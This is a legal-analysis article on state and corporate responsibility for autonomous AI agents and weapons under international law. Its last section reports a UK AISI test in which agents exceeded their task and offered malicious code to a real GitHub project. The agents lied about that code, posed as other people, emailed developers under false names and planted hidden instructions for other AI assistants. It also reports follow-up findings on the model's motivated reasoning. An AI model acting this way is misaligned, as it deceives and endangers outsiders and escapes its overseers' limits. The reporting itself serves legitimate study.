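# Who answers for autonomous AI agents that act across borders: states, firms and legal personhood

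## How the law decides whose act it is

When an AI agent run in one country harms a person, a ship or a computer network in another, two bodies of law help determine who is responsible. International law governs what states owe one another. National law, which differs from country to country, governs what companies and individuals owe the people they harm. Courts and diplomats made most of these rules before AI agents existed, for soldiers, officials, contractors and companies, and much of the difficulty is in deciding which of those an agent's operator resembles.

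### AI agents and borders

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on other systems without a human approving each step. A program that reads an inbox, works out who needs an answer, logs in to a booking site and pays for a ticket is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts an email is not. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar definition and extends it to drones, vehicles and robots that carry such software, and to copies an agent makes of itself.

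An agent reaches a server abroad the same way it reaches one next door, through a network address and whatever passwords or keys it holds. The person who set the goal may not know which country the server is in. Shared technical standards extend the agent's reach. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data sources, and the Agent2Agent Protocol lets agents from different organisations exchange messages. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives an example of how far the result can depart from the request. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent sets up a group of smaller agents to collect material. These copy large amounts of copyrighted and confidential data from sources, and therefore countries, that the user did not choose.

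### Technical and legal attribution

Security engineers and lawyers mean different things by "attribution." Technical attribution is finding out which machine, group or operator was behind an event. Legal attribution is applying legal rules to decide whether conduct counts as the act of a particular state or legal person. An investigator who traces an intrusion to a rented server, and the server to an account that a named company pays for, has done the technical part. If a government hired that company, whether the company's conduct counts as the government's act is a legal question that cannot be answered from server logs alone.

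For states, the main legal authority on attribution is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), which lawyers usually call the ILC Articles. The Commission is the UN's expert body for writing down and developing international law. Its commentary treats attribution as a judgement under legal criteria, which causation alone does not satisfy. The facts still have to be established first, and the Commission quotes a 1987 ruling of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal that a claimant must "identify with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State".

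Better technical records would help more with identifying the actors than with establishing the association. Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly gave it its authority. They call this the "legal attribution gap". They are proposing a registry to close it, which gives them a reason to define the gap broadly. But their narrower point seems right, because a login token is evidence of permission and shows little about who must pay.

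### A state's responsibility and a firm's liability

A state that breaks international law incurs international responsibility. The injured state can demand that it end the breach, give assurances against a repeat where appropriate, and make reparation. A firm's liability arises under national law. The hospital or its insurer sues the firm in court, under rules such as negligence or product liability, and usually asks for money. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian decision, *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also cite a suit that the State of California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

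Under the ILC Articles, California is a territorial unit of the United States, not a state, so the official conduct of its authorities is the conduct of the United States.

One event can give rise to both kinds of answerability, but the result under national law does not determine the result under international law. In a draft commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) cites the *Wimbledon* case of 1923, in which Germany had refused a ship passage through the Kiel Canal and cited its own neutrality orders as a defence. The Permanent Court of International Justice rejected that defence because the Treaty of Versailles obliged Germany to let the ship through. By the same reasoning, if a government's statutes allow its agencies to run AI agents against foreign networks, those statutes give it no defence under international law. An official's act can also be illegal under national law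 without breaching the state's international obligations.

### The two elements of state responsibility

Under Article 2 of the ILC Articles, a state is responsible only if an act or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. An intrusion by a government department creates no responsibility if it breaches no obligation. Even a devastating intrusion creates none if the people behind it have no connection to any government, unless a state has failed in some duty of its own.

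States' obligations come from treaties and customary law, not from the Articles. Customary law consists of the rules that bind states because states follow them in the belief that the law requires it. There is no general requirement that the state intended harm, was careless or caused damage; whether any of these is needed depends on the particular obligation. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, contrasts this with prosecutions for war crimes, where the mental state of the accused is part of the offence.

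According to the Commission, a state can act only through people, so nothing counts as an "act of the State" unless a person or a group of people did something or failed to do something. Lawyers disagree about what meets this requirement when an AI agent selected the step that caused the damage.

Five of the Articles on attribution do most of the work in disputes about AI agents:

- Article 4: the conduct of a state organ, meaning a person or body that forms part of the state, from a minister to a town mayor, is the state's own when the organ acts officially.
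- Article 5: the same goes for an outside body, even a private company, that national law has empowered to exercise governmental authority, while it is using that authority.
- Article 7: organs and empowered bodies acting in their official capacity still commit the state when they exceed their powers or disobey orders.
- Article 8: private conduct is the state's if those involved act on its instructions or under its direction or control, though courts have differed over how much control that takes.
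- Article 11: conduct that would otherwise be private becomes the state's to the extent that the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own.

The Commission gives several examples. If a railway company has police powers, its use of them is an act of the state, but its ticket sales are not. Two Mexican army officers tried to extort money from a French national, took him to a barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because they had used their status as officers and the means that came with it. When militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran, Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, treated the continuing occupation as Iran's own act once Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities had endorsed it.

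A state is not responsible for private conduct that falls outside the attribution rules, even if the person is its national or the company is on its register. The Commission explains that international law limits responsibility this way partly to confine it to conduct that engages the state as an organisation, and partly to respect the autonomy of people acting on their own account. An agent's acts are not attributed to the United States just because the company running it is incorporated in Delaware. The United States may still face a claim that it failed in due diligence, its own duty to take reasonable steps against harm to other states.

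### The standing of the Articles

Governments and courts routinely rely on the ILC Articles, even though the Articles are not a treaty. The Commission described its work as part codification and part "progressive development", so some provisions started with more support in existing law than others. Article 4 is among the most firmly established, since the ICJ has held that its rule is customary law.

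Governments have argued for more than two decades over whether to turn the Articles into a convention. The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* summarises the latest round, in October and November 2025. Supporters of a convention wanted more legal certainty, and several also wanted a procedure for settling disputes. Opponents feared that negotiations would upset a balance on which courts already rely, and some said that the Articles already largely reflect customary law. Some delegations noted that courts rarely or never cite certain provisions. The United Kingdom's delegate, in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025), ranked the Articles among the Commission's most important achievements, while the American delegate, in the United States Mission to the United Nations' *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee*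 (2025), spoke more coolly of "useful guidance". The General Assembly will take the matter up again in 2028. Until then, a state injured by a foreign AI agent can cite the Articles as evidence of custom, but it should be ready to prove that a particular rule is customary if the other side disputes it.

### Legal persons

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name, such as a human being or a company. A company has no body or mind, but it can own a building, sign a contract and lose a lawsuit. In 1819 the United States Supreme Court called the corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". Mukherjee and Chang write that an AI system, by contrast, is currently property, so it holds no rights, owes no duties and cannot be a defendant. A dog has the same status, so a person bitten by one sues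 its owner.

An actor has never needed legal personality for someone else to be liable for what it does. Mukherjee and Chang cite Roman law, which denied slaves legal personality but let some of them run a business with a fund called a *peculium*. If the slave had acted on the master's orders, creditors could sue the master for the whole debt. Otherwise, they could sue the master over dealings with the fund, but only up to its value.

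Legal personality in national law is separate from legal personality in international law. In many countries a ministry or state agency is a legal person with its own accounts and debts. In international law the state is a single person, and the Commission states explicitly that a government cannot avoid responsibility by dividing itself into separate legal persons. Some bodies other than states also have international personality, including the United Nations, whose personality the ICJ recognised in 1949. An ordinary company is a full legal person before national courts, but the ILC Articles do not govern its responsibility.

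If a parliament made AI agents legal persons, it would change who could own property and who could be a defendant in that country's courts, but it would not create a new person in international law. Nor would it let a ministry escape responsibility by registering its agent as a separate person and then using it for official work, because the Commission's test is whether a body in fact acts as an organ of the state, whatever national law calls it.

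### Immunity from foreign courts

Sovereign immunity protects a state, its property and its ships from another state's courts, enforcement and seizure. It rests on the legal equality of states, which *Separate Opinion of Judge Keith* (Keith, 2012) traces to Article 2 of the UN Charter. A United Nations (2004) convention on the subject needs thirty ratifications and is not yet in force, so customary law and national statutes still govern immunity for most purposes.

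A state can be immune from suit and still have broken international law. The International Court of Justice's *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012), a case between Germany and Italy, illustrates this clearly. Italian courts had awarded damages against Germany to people it had used as forced labour in the Second World War. Germany did not dispute that the forced labour was unlawful, but the Court still held that Italy had broken international law by denying Germany immunity. The Court treated immunity as a procedural matter, which determines whether a particular court may hear a claim and leaves open whether the defendant acted unlawfully. It also treated immunity from enforcement separately from immunity from suit. The enforcement issue concerned a legal charge on Villa Vigoni, a German state property in Italy.

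Tamoud (2025), in *Goethe, Homeless in Rome?*, argues that the Court read the earlier case law and legislation inaccurately and incompletely, and so adopted a stricter version of immunity than they supported. The objection is about how far immunity should extend when the underlying wrong is grave, not about the distinction between immunity and responsibility.

Attribution and immunity also have different boundaries. Many national courts grant a state immunity for its sovereign acts, such as those of its armed forces, but not for its commercial ones. The Commission regards that distinction as irrelevant to attribution, because a ministry that signs a purchase contract is still acting as the state. An act can therefore be attributed to a state even when immunity does not cover it.

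### The responsibility gap argument

*The Responsibility Gap*, a 2004 article by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, has shaped much of the later debate about AI and blame.

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. With a machine that goes on learning in use, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can do so, even in principle.
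3. For some of the harm that such machines cause, then, there is nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.

Mukherjee and Chang think the problem grows when agents launch other agents, since a user's general instruction doesn't show that the user knew about the harmful step or could practically supervise it. They propose that courts use evidence of how the system operated to trace the harm back to human choices. They do not conclude that AI should become a legal person.

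Most of the disagreement is about Premise 1. Blycha and colleagues reply that negligence law requires the defendant to have been able to foresee the kind of harm, and that the exact way it came about matters much less. Reports of agents exceeding their instructions are public, so a firm that deploys one should know that it might do the same. Premise 1 is even less applicable to state responsibility, which has no general requirement of fault. The difficulty there is the requirement of human conduct. Boutin accepts that an operator with only nominal supervision of an AI system may have contributed no relevant conduct, and looks instead to the people who developed it, bought it or decided to deploy it.

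A victim can also go without a remedy for reasons unrelated to prediction, even when somebody is responsible. The responsible state may be immune in the only court the victim can reach, or investigators may never find the operator. Disputes over misfired weapons, escaped test agents and seized drones therefore test Matthias's argument only to the extent that unpredictability, rather than immunity or anonymity, blocks the claim.

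### One agent, four operators

Suppose an AI agent running on servers in State A is assigned to find weaknesses in widely used record-keeping software. It gets into a hospital network in State B and corrupts the patient records, and the hospital has to turn ambulances away. The rows below vary the operator and keep the code, the intrusion and the damage the same.

| Who runs the agent | Question between the two states | Question for the hospital's lawyers |
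|---|---|---|
| (a) A ministry of State A | Is the intrusion the ministry's official conduct under Articles 4 and 7, even if nobody there wanted it, and which obligation to State B does it breach? | Does immunity stop a court in State B from hearing a claim against State A? |
| (b) A contractor for that ministry | Had State A's law given the contractor governmental authority (Article 5), or did State A instruct, direct or control the operation (Article 8)? | Is the contractor liable as an ordinary company, or can it shelter behind its client's immunity? |
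| (c) A private firm | Did State A fail to take reasonable steps of its own, or later adopt the intrusion (Article 11)? | Which firm is liable, the one that built the agent or the one that deployed it, and under which country's law? |
| (d) An operator nobody can identify | Can State B show with reasonable certainty who acted and how they were connected to State A? | Is there anyone to name as a defendant? |

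An incident may move between rows as evidence emerges. Most intrusions begin in row (d), because at first the hospital knows only that its records are wrong. Investigators may then find a company's account, which moves the case to row (c), and months later they may find a government contract, which moves it to row (b). State B often has to decide how to respond before that evidence is available.

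## When an autonomous weapon hits the wrong target

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that merges radar tracks and other data into one picture for the crew. The crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter, and some of them reported that it was descending towards the ship. Navy investigators later found that Aegis had correctly recorded the plane climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor, but the crew had misread the data under stress.

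Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, relying mainly on two civil aviation treaties. The United States argued that the ship had acted in self-defence. The governments settled in February 1996, before the Court had ruled on any substantive issue. The United States did not admit liability, but it expressed deep regret and agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranians killed, as part of a $131.8 million package that also settled other claims.

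Attribution was straightforward in this case. A warship's crew belongs to the armed forces, which are a state organ under Article 4 of the ILC Articles, so the shooting was an act of the United States whether or not the captain was right to fire. The governments disagreed about whether the shooting was lawful.

Suppose the ship's system had classified the Airbus as hostile and launched the missiles without anyone approving the shot. Lawyers have argued for more than a decade about whether such a launch would still be an act of the state.

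### Weapons that select targets

The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, provisionally characterises such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. "Select" suggests more freedom than existing systems have. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) explains that ship defences such as the American Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper compare heat, radar emissions, shape or trajectory with a library of patterns defined by people. The weapon picks out a particular missile only after people have decided that it should shoot at missiles. Pacholska reserves the term "fully autonomous" for a weapon that could change its own rules of operation beyond a framework set in advance, and wrote in 2022 that none existed.

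Machine learning makes that distinction less clear. Gaeta (2024) notes in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that some loitering munitions, drones that circle an area until they find a target, already use learned models whose behaviour neither programmer nor user can fully predict.

A useful test case is a weapon that keeps learning after deployment. Suppose a navy installs an air defence system that passes its tests and then adjusts its classifier using what its sensors record at sea. Four months later, it shoots down an airliner because it has learned to treat any aircraft climbing steeply from a certain airfield as hostile, a rule that no programmer wrote and no officer knew about.

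### The decision to deploy

Boutin adds that the human conduct must have caused the breach or helped to cause it. She then looks for the people whose choices mattered. If a soldier uses object recognition as a vision aid and can also see the target, the soldier's conduct is enough. The operator of an air defence system in automatic mode may be able to abort an attack but has little time and a poor view of what is happening, so Boutin looks to whoever activated the system and set its limits. If software recommends targets and an officer approves each strike, attribution can rest on the approval or, if that was only nominal, on the earlier decision to adopt the software. All these people work for the armed forces or the government, so Article 4 covers them.

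She is less confident about future systems that might evolve beyond human control, where the link to any human choice could be "too vague and weak". One solution would be to treat the machine as an agent acting on the state's instructions under Article 8. But she would rather preserve the role of humans, and she calls this approach problematic because it implies that machines are independent subjects and so indirectly supports giving them legal personality.

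Boutin's framework seems to cover the learning air defence system fairly well, because officers chose to deploy a system that would keep changing and someone chose not to freeze it or test it again. The framework would be harder to apply if the system had changed so much that the decision to deploy it no longer explained the shot, and Boutin doesn't say how much change is too much.

### Organs made of people

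The legal scholar Jaemin Lee has made the more radical suggestion that a sufficiently independent AI system might itself be an "organ" or "entity" of the state. Article 4 of the ILC Articles appears to leave room for this, because it refers to a state's internal law to identify its organs. Rohit Gupta replies in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024) that "organs", "entities" and "groups of persons" in the Articles all refer to human beings, since autonomous AI was science fiction when they were drafted. On this reading, a parliament could not make a missile battery an organ by statute. The rule on organs that exceed their authority would likewise apply to the commander who approved the system, not to the system.

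Gupta still holds states responsible for the AI systems they use today, through the people who deploy them. For a fully autonomous system that goes beyond its mandate, Gupta falls back on a state's duty to protect people and other states from harm arising under its control. Gupta admits this is a weaker basis for a claim. A state could reply that it had made its best efforts, or that nobody could have foreseen what an opaque model would do.

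The reading of "organ" is convincing, and Boutin reads the Articles the same way. The fallback fits a naval missile badly, though, because lawyers mostly use duties of prevention for harm that private people cause, and here the state's own navy bought the weapon, armed it and switched it on. The airliner's home state would have to show that the navy had been careless, which it would not have to do to attribute an ordinary missile strike. Gupta is also wrong to say that Boutin absolves the state for highly autonomous systems. Boutin raises the possibility of using Article 8, with the reservations already described, and concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states.

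### The weapon as an agent of the state

Pacholska thinks the law already makes the state responsible, because the commander who uses a fully autonomous weapon is a state organ. She proposes changing it, mainly out of fairness to commanders. A complex weapon might pass its legal review and then malfunction in conditions just like those of its tests. She argues that if the state's responsibility depends on wrongful conduct by the commander, the commander would have to face disciplinary or criminal charges.

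She would instead attribute the weapon's conduct directly to the state. The International Law Commission's commentary often uses the phrase "organs or agents", and in 1949 the International Court of Justice described an agent of the United Nations as "any person through whom it acts". She thinks nothing in that description excludes objects, so she would read Article 4 as covering agents, including weapons. This reading would not give the weapon legal personality or moral standing.

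The obvious obstacle is the word "person". Gupta objects that the proposal relies on the absence of any prohibition and has no positive basis in law. The fairness argument also looks weaker given that state responsibility does not generally depend on fault. A tribunal could hold a navy's attack unlawful without finding that the captain deserved punishment.

Her proposal would help in the case of the learning weapon, since nobody would have to work out which officer's decision counted. But it would be unclear how to apply rules that depend on what an attacker knew or intended. Pacholska accepts that applying the rules on human organs to machines needs more research.

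### Attribution without causation

For Gaeta, the attribution problem does not arise in the first place. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Attribution is a legal operation and does not depend on who or what physically caused the breach.
2. A person's conduct is the state's when that person is performing a function of the state.
3. Members of the armed forces who launch an attack are performing such a function, whatever weapon they use.
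4. The attack is therefore the state's act, even if the weapon hits something that nobody meant it to hit.

There is good authority for the first premise. Roberto Ago, whose reports to the International Law Commission were the basis for the attribution rules, wrote that attribution has "nothing to do with a link of natural causality", and the Commission followed him. Gaeta uses this point against Boutin. If the decision to switch on an automatic air defence system is a close enough cause, it is hard to see why the decision to switch on a more advanced one would not be. And if such a loose causal link is enough, the requirement excludes nothing when a state's own personnel have acted. Boutin's framework does not obviously resolve this objection.

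The laws of war support the same conclusion. Article 91 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Some commentators think this covers even what soldiers do in a private capacity. Gaeta also fears that armies, which already disclose little about their attacks, could start blaming software that nobody can explain.

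The learning weapon raises no difficulty for her account, because the crew activated it as part of their duties. A harder case would be a system that switched itself on in port and fired when nobody had begun an attack. Her third premise would then have to cover installing and maintaining the weapon as well as launching an attack. That seems a modest extension, since arming a warship is as much a function of the state as firing its missiles. Her account is the most persuasive of these for weapons that a state's own forces deploy.

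### Is an honest mistake a breach?

For the airliner's home state, proving a breach is often harder than proving attribution.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to an armed conflict to distinguish between civilians and combatants and never to direct attacks at civilians. The principle of precaution requires them to take all feasible steps to verify a target before attacking. Lawyers disagree about whether forces breach the principle of distinction if they do everything feasible and still attack civilians they have mistaken for fighters.

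Pacholska imagines villagers, carrying machetes for protection, who flee towards a military base at night and are flagged as a threat by its defence system. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check and authorises fire after they confirm hostile intent. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without any separate check. She concludes that the first attack breaches nothing if no further precaution was feasible, and that the second breaches both principles. She argues that any gap in responsibility in the first version comes from the laws of war, because it would exist whether the bad information came from software or from a sentry.

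Pacholska's view that an honest and reasonable mistake is not a breach has some support. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission declined to find Eritrea responsible for destroying certain civilian property because the evidence did not suggest an intention to target civilians "or other unlawful conduct". In 2017 the High Court in London described distinction as a ban on intentional attacks against civilians. Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken similar positions. Pacholska calls this support modest, and the 2005 award is only indirect support because it concerned damage from shelling rather than mistaken identity.

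The wording of the First Additional Protocol supports the other side. Its basic rule on distinction mentions no mental state, but its list of grave breaches expressly requires that an attack on civilians be wilful. Gaeta takes the stricter view that a state breaks many of these rules, including the ban on attacking civilians, even when its mistake is honest and reasonable.

The Iran Air settlement does not show whether states regard mistaken attacks as violations. Some scholars have argued that states do not, because they pay for such attacks without admitting responsibility. Pacholska rejects this inference because states also pay without admitting responsibility after obvious violations.

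### Whose mistake?

An honest mistake is a false belief that someone reasonably held. If the *Vincennes* had fired automatically, perhaps nobody on board would have held any belief about the Airbus. The question would then be whether the commander reasonably believed that the system could tell an airliner from a fighter. Pacholska quotes other scholars who argue that people cannot meet their obligations when they decide to use a weapon if they cannot foresee that it "will engage only legal targets".

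Test results can make that belief reasonable if the system stays the same. With the learning system, the navy tested one version and a later version fired. The longer the system learns without a new test, the less the original results support the belief. The navy could reply that it checked the system regularly and saw no sign of the new rule. If the records confirm this, the mistake starts to look reasonable again.

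Skipping a human check is not necessarily a failure of precaution. If sentries in the dark make more errors than the sensors do, asking them may add little. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, challenges both the claim that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people and the idea that there will always be accountability gaps for targeting mistakes. The *Vincennes* is hard to use as evidence in this debate. The ship's sensors correctly showed the plane climbing and its crew got this wrong, but measuring a plane's altitude is much easier than deciding what the plane is.

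The excuse of an honest mistake may not work a second time. Gaeta cites a report by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who points out that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to be present in every identical copy. If a ship's weapon shoots down an airliner by mistake and the navy leaves the same software running on its other ships, it would struggle to call the next loss an honest mistake. Gaeta suggests that an individual who attacks with a system already known to have hit unintended targets might even have the intent needed for a war crime.

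A state can also breach international law before a weapon is fired. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Boutin argues that a state must build compliance into a system from the start, and that it fails in its duty if it keeps developing technology it knows cannot comply. For a weapon that learns, reviewers would have to examine both the version delivered to the navy and how it could change. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, so another state could not hold it to Article 36 as a treaty obligation.

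### Self-defence and excuses

In 1988 the United States said it had shot down Flight 655 in self-defence. A state may use force in self-defence against an armed attack, but Flight 655 was not attacking anyone. No ruling in that case decided whether an honest but mistaken belief that the aircraft was attacking would have been enough to justify the use of force.

The closest guidance comes from another dispute over the same period of fighting in the Gulf. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice considered American attacks on Iranian platforms and held that the requirement of necessity in self-defence is "strict and objective", with no "measure of discretion" for the state using force. That wording weakens the self-defence claim of a state whose weapon mistakes an airliner for a fighter, although the Court was not dealing with a misidentified target.

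The ILC Articles list six circumstances that can excuse otherwise wrongful conduct: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. Mistake of fact is not among them, so a mistake helps the state only if the obligation in question allows for mistakes or the facts fit one of the six.

Gaeta thinks force majeure is the only defence that might apply when a weapon hits an unintended target, but doubts that states could easily meet its conditions. Force majeure covers an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes compliance materially impossible. Pacholska writes that a simple mechanical malfunction usually qualifies, and distinguishes it from a design failure. The learning air defence system looks closer to a design problem. A state also cannot rely on force majeure if it assumed the risk of the situation, as a navy arguably does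 when it deliberately fields software that changes in use.

### War torts

If an honest mistake breaches no international obligation, the victims' families have no legal claim under the rules on state responsibility. The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts" to fill this gap. In a 2016 article, she argued that autonomous weapons could commit serious violations of the laws of war without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that states should be strictly liable for the resulting injuries, meaning they would have to pay without proof of fault. In a 2022 article, she extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks.

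Under that broader version, Iran would not have needed to prove that the *Vincennes* had acted unlawfully. The payment to the families would have been legally required, whereas in 1996 it depended on what the United States was willing to offer. International law already makes states pay for some damage that their space objects cause, even if the states are not at fault. Boutin thinks strict liability for military AI deserves discussion because such systems are unpredictable, but says it would require new rules.

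One objection is that the states most likely to field these weapons would have to agree to pay for the harm they cause. A government might also come to treat compensation as the price of an attack, with less pressure to find out what went wrong. If the rule covered only autonomous weapons, armed forces could avoid it by having someone approve every strike without really checking, or by using a cruder weapon that killed more civilians. Crootof's broader version removes that incentive, but it would make states liable for nearly all the civilian harm they cause in war, so they would be even less likely to agree to it. Neither version gives a family a way to collect from a state that refuses to pay.

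### What the UN talks have settled

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. According to Pacholska, the treaty's expert group wrote in 2022 that a state is responsible for all its internationally wrongful acts, including those "potentially involving" these weapons. The group added that the humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with the laws of war. The first statement closely follows Article 1 of the ILC Articles. It applies only if there has been a wrongful act, and it does not specify when a machine's error is one.

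Later drafts more directly addressed the argument that the machine is to blame. *Box V* (2026), a statement to the group's March session by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, says the text recognised that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". The UN General Assembly, in resolution 80/57, also stressed the human role in the use of force as a way to ensure responsibility and accountability. Such language would make it harder for a state to deny responsibility for a strike because software selected the target. It is compatible with Pacholska's proposal to attribute the weapon's conduct to the state and hold the state responsible, but it does not settle whether an honest mistake is a breach.

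The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. Italy's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) said the treaty's 128 parties had agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons and their use. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks but was enough to start negotiating a treaty.

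JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the treaty's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already governs the technology. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

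The delegates instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended this as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. If an autonomous weapon shoots down an airliner before the experts finish, the two governments will have to argue about it under the existing laws of war, the UN Charter and the ILC Articles.

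## A British government test whose AI agents targeted strangers online

States also run AI agents in peacetime, for purposes unrelated to weapons. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced AI models can do, including whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in one of its tests went onto the open internet and tried to deceive people who had no part in the test.

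### What the agents did

The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Each agent had to get through a range on its own, for instance to reach a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. They allowed internet access, partly so the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. They wanted to measure the most the models could do.

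In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent offered malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, the American code-sharing site. Sinan Can Demir, a Turkish student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the code and posted a warning. Reuters reports that the agent insisted the code was harmless, and that a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany, agreed. Demir began to wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly, but he stood by his warning after checking his suspicions with Anthropic's own Claude chatbot. The project's developer rejected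 the code.

The agent also emailed developers under false names and left hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. In separate runs, some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left on GitHub.

On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and the institute stopped every run within about an hour. Its investigators found no real-world harm, though AISI concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. Some agents had the wrong prompt, which led them to conclude that they could not finish the task within its limits. Others had the right instructions but still exceeded those limits. The agents had not been told whether they could deceive people.

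### The October follow-up

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for the institute in a simulation with no internet connection. On long tasks, software periodically condenses an agent's earlier work into a summary that the agent continues from. The researchers made up to 16 additions to this summary, giving evidence that the project's developer was a real person unconnected with the test. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, after about four additions it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they let it carry on with the task, it attacked in every sample they observed, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

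The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 often inferred that the developer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid inferences the researchers found supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

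The researchers also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four models did so in 0.3% to 8% of samples, and two never did. The low figures are hard to interpret because newer Anthropic models often suspected that their alignment was being tested and may have behaved better as a result. GPT-6 Astra usually reasoned that its tool results were fake, so its figure may overstate how often it would do this on the real internet.

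If a legal rule depends on what a state knew, what matters is what its officials knew, not what the model believed. In July, officials could plausibly say that they had not expected agents to target real people, although AISI admits that it had been too slow to reconsider the risks of internet access as models improved. Officials who gave agents the same freedom in a similar test after October would find it much harder to say they had not expected this.

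### A research body is still part of the state

The American law firm Lowenstein Sandler has analysed the incident for company lawyers, mainly under private law. Narayan (2026), the UK's minister for AI, took no legal position in *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament. No analysis under the law of state responsibility appears to have been published, so what follows applies the ILC Articles directly to the known facts.

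Article 4 is the easy part of the analysis because the institute belongs to the British state. The institute describes itself, on the page that carries the paper by Järviniemi and colleagues, as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Cabinet Office now oversees it, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, but changing ministries doesn't take it outside the state. In a founding document, the UK Government called it the next step after "the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI".

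Article 4 covers organs that perform legislative, executive, judicial "or any other functions", so it wouldn't help the UK to object that testing software is research, which a university might also do, and not an exercise of public power. The objection would be stronger if the government had set up the institute as a separate company. Article 5 would then require that British law had given the company governmental authority, and running a cyber range arguably doesn't need any. If Article 5 didn't apply, a claimant would have to show under Article 8 that ministers had instructed, directed or controlled the test.

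### When nobody ordered the deception

Narayan told Parliament that how an agent went about its task "was decided by the agent alone". That may be accurate, but it would be a poor defence.

The classic authority for Article 7, the rule on officials who exceed their powers, is the *Caire* award of 1929. Two Mexican officers had shot a French national, and the decision depended on their use of their official status and means.

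The *Mallén* case of 1927 shows the limit of a state's responsibility for its officials' acts. A deputy constable from Texas attacked a Mexican consul out of personal malice, and a claims commission treated this as a private act. He later attacked the consul again, showed his badge and took him to jail. The commission held the United States responsible for that second attack.

The institute's agent looks much more like the officers in *Caire* than the constable in his first attack. It used the institute's machines and internet connection, and an unfiltered version of the model that the public could not get. Everything it did was in pursuit of the task officials had set. It is hard to see how an agent could act in a private capacity, as a constable with a private grudge can.

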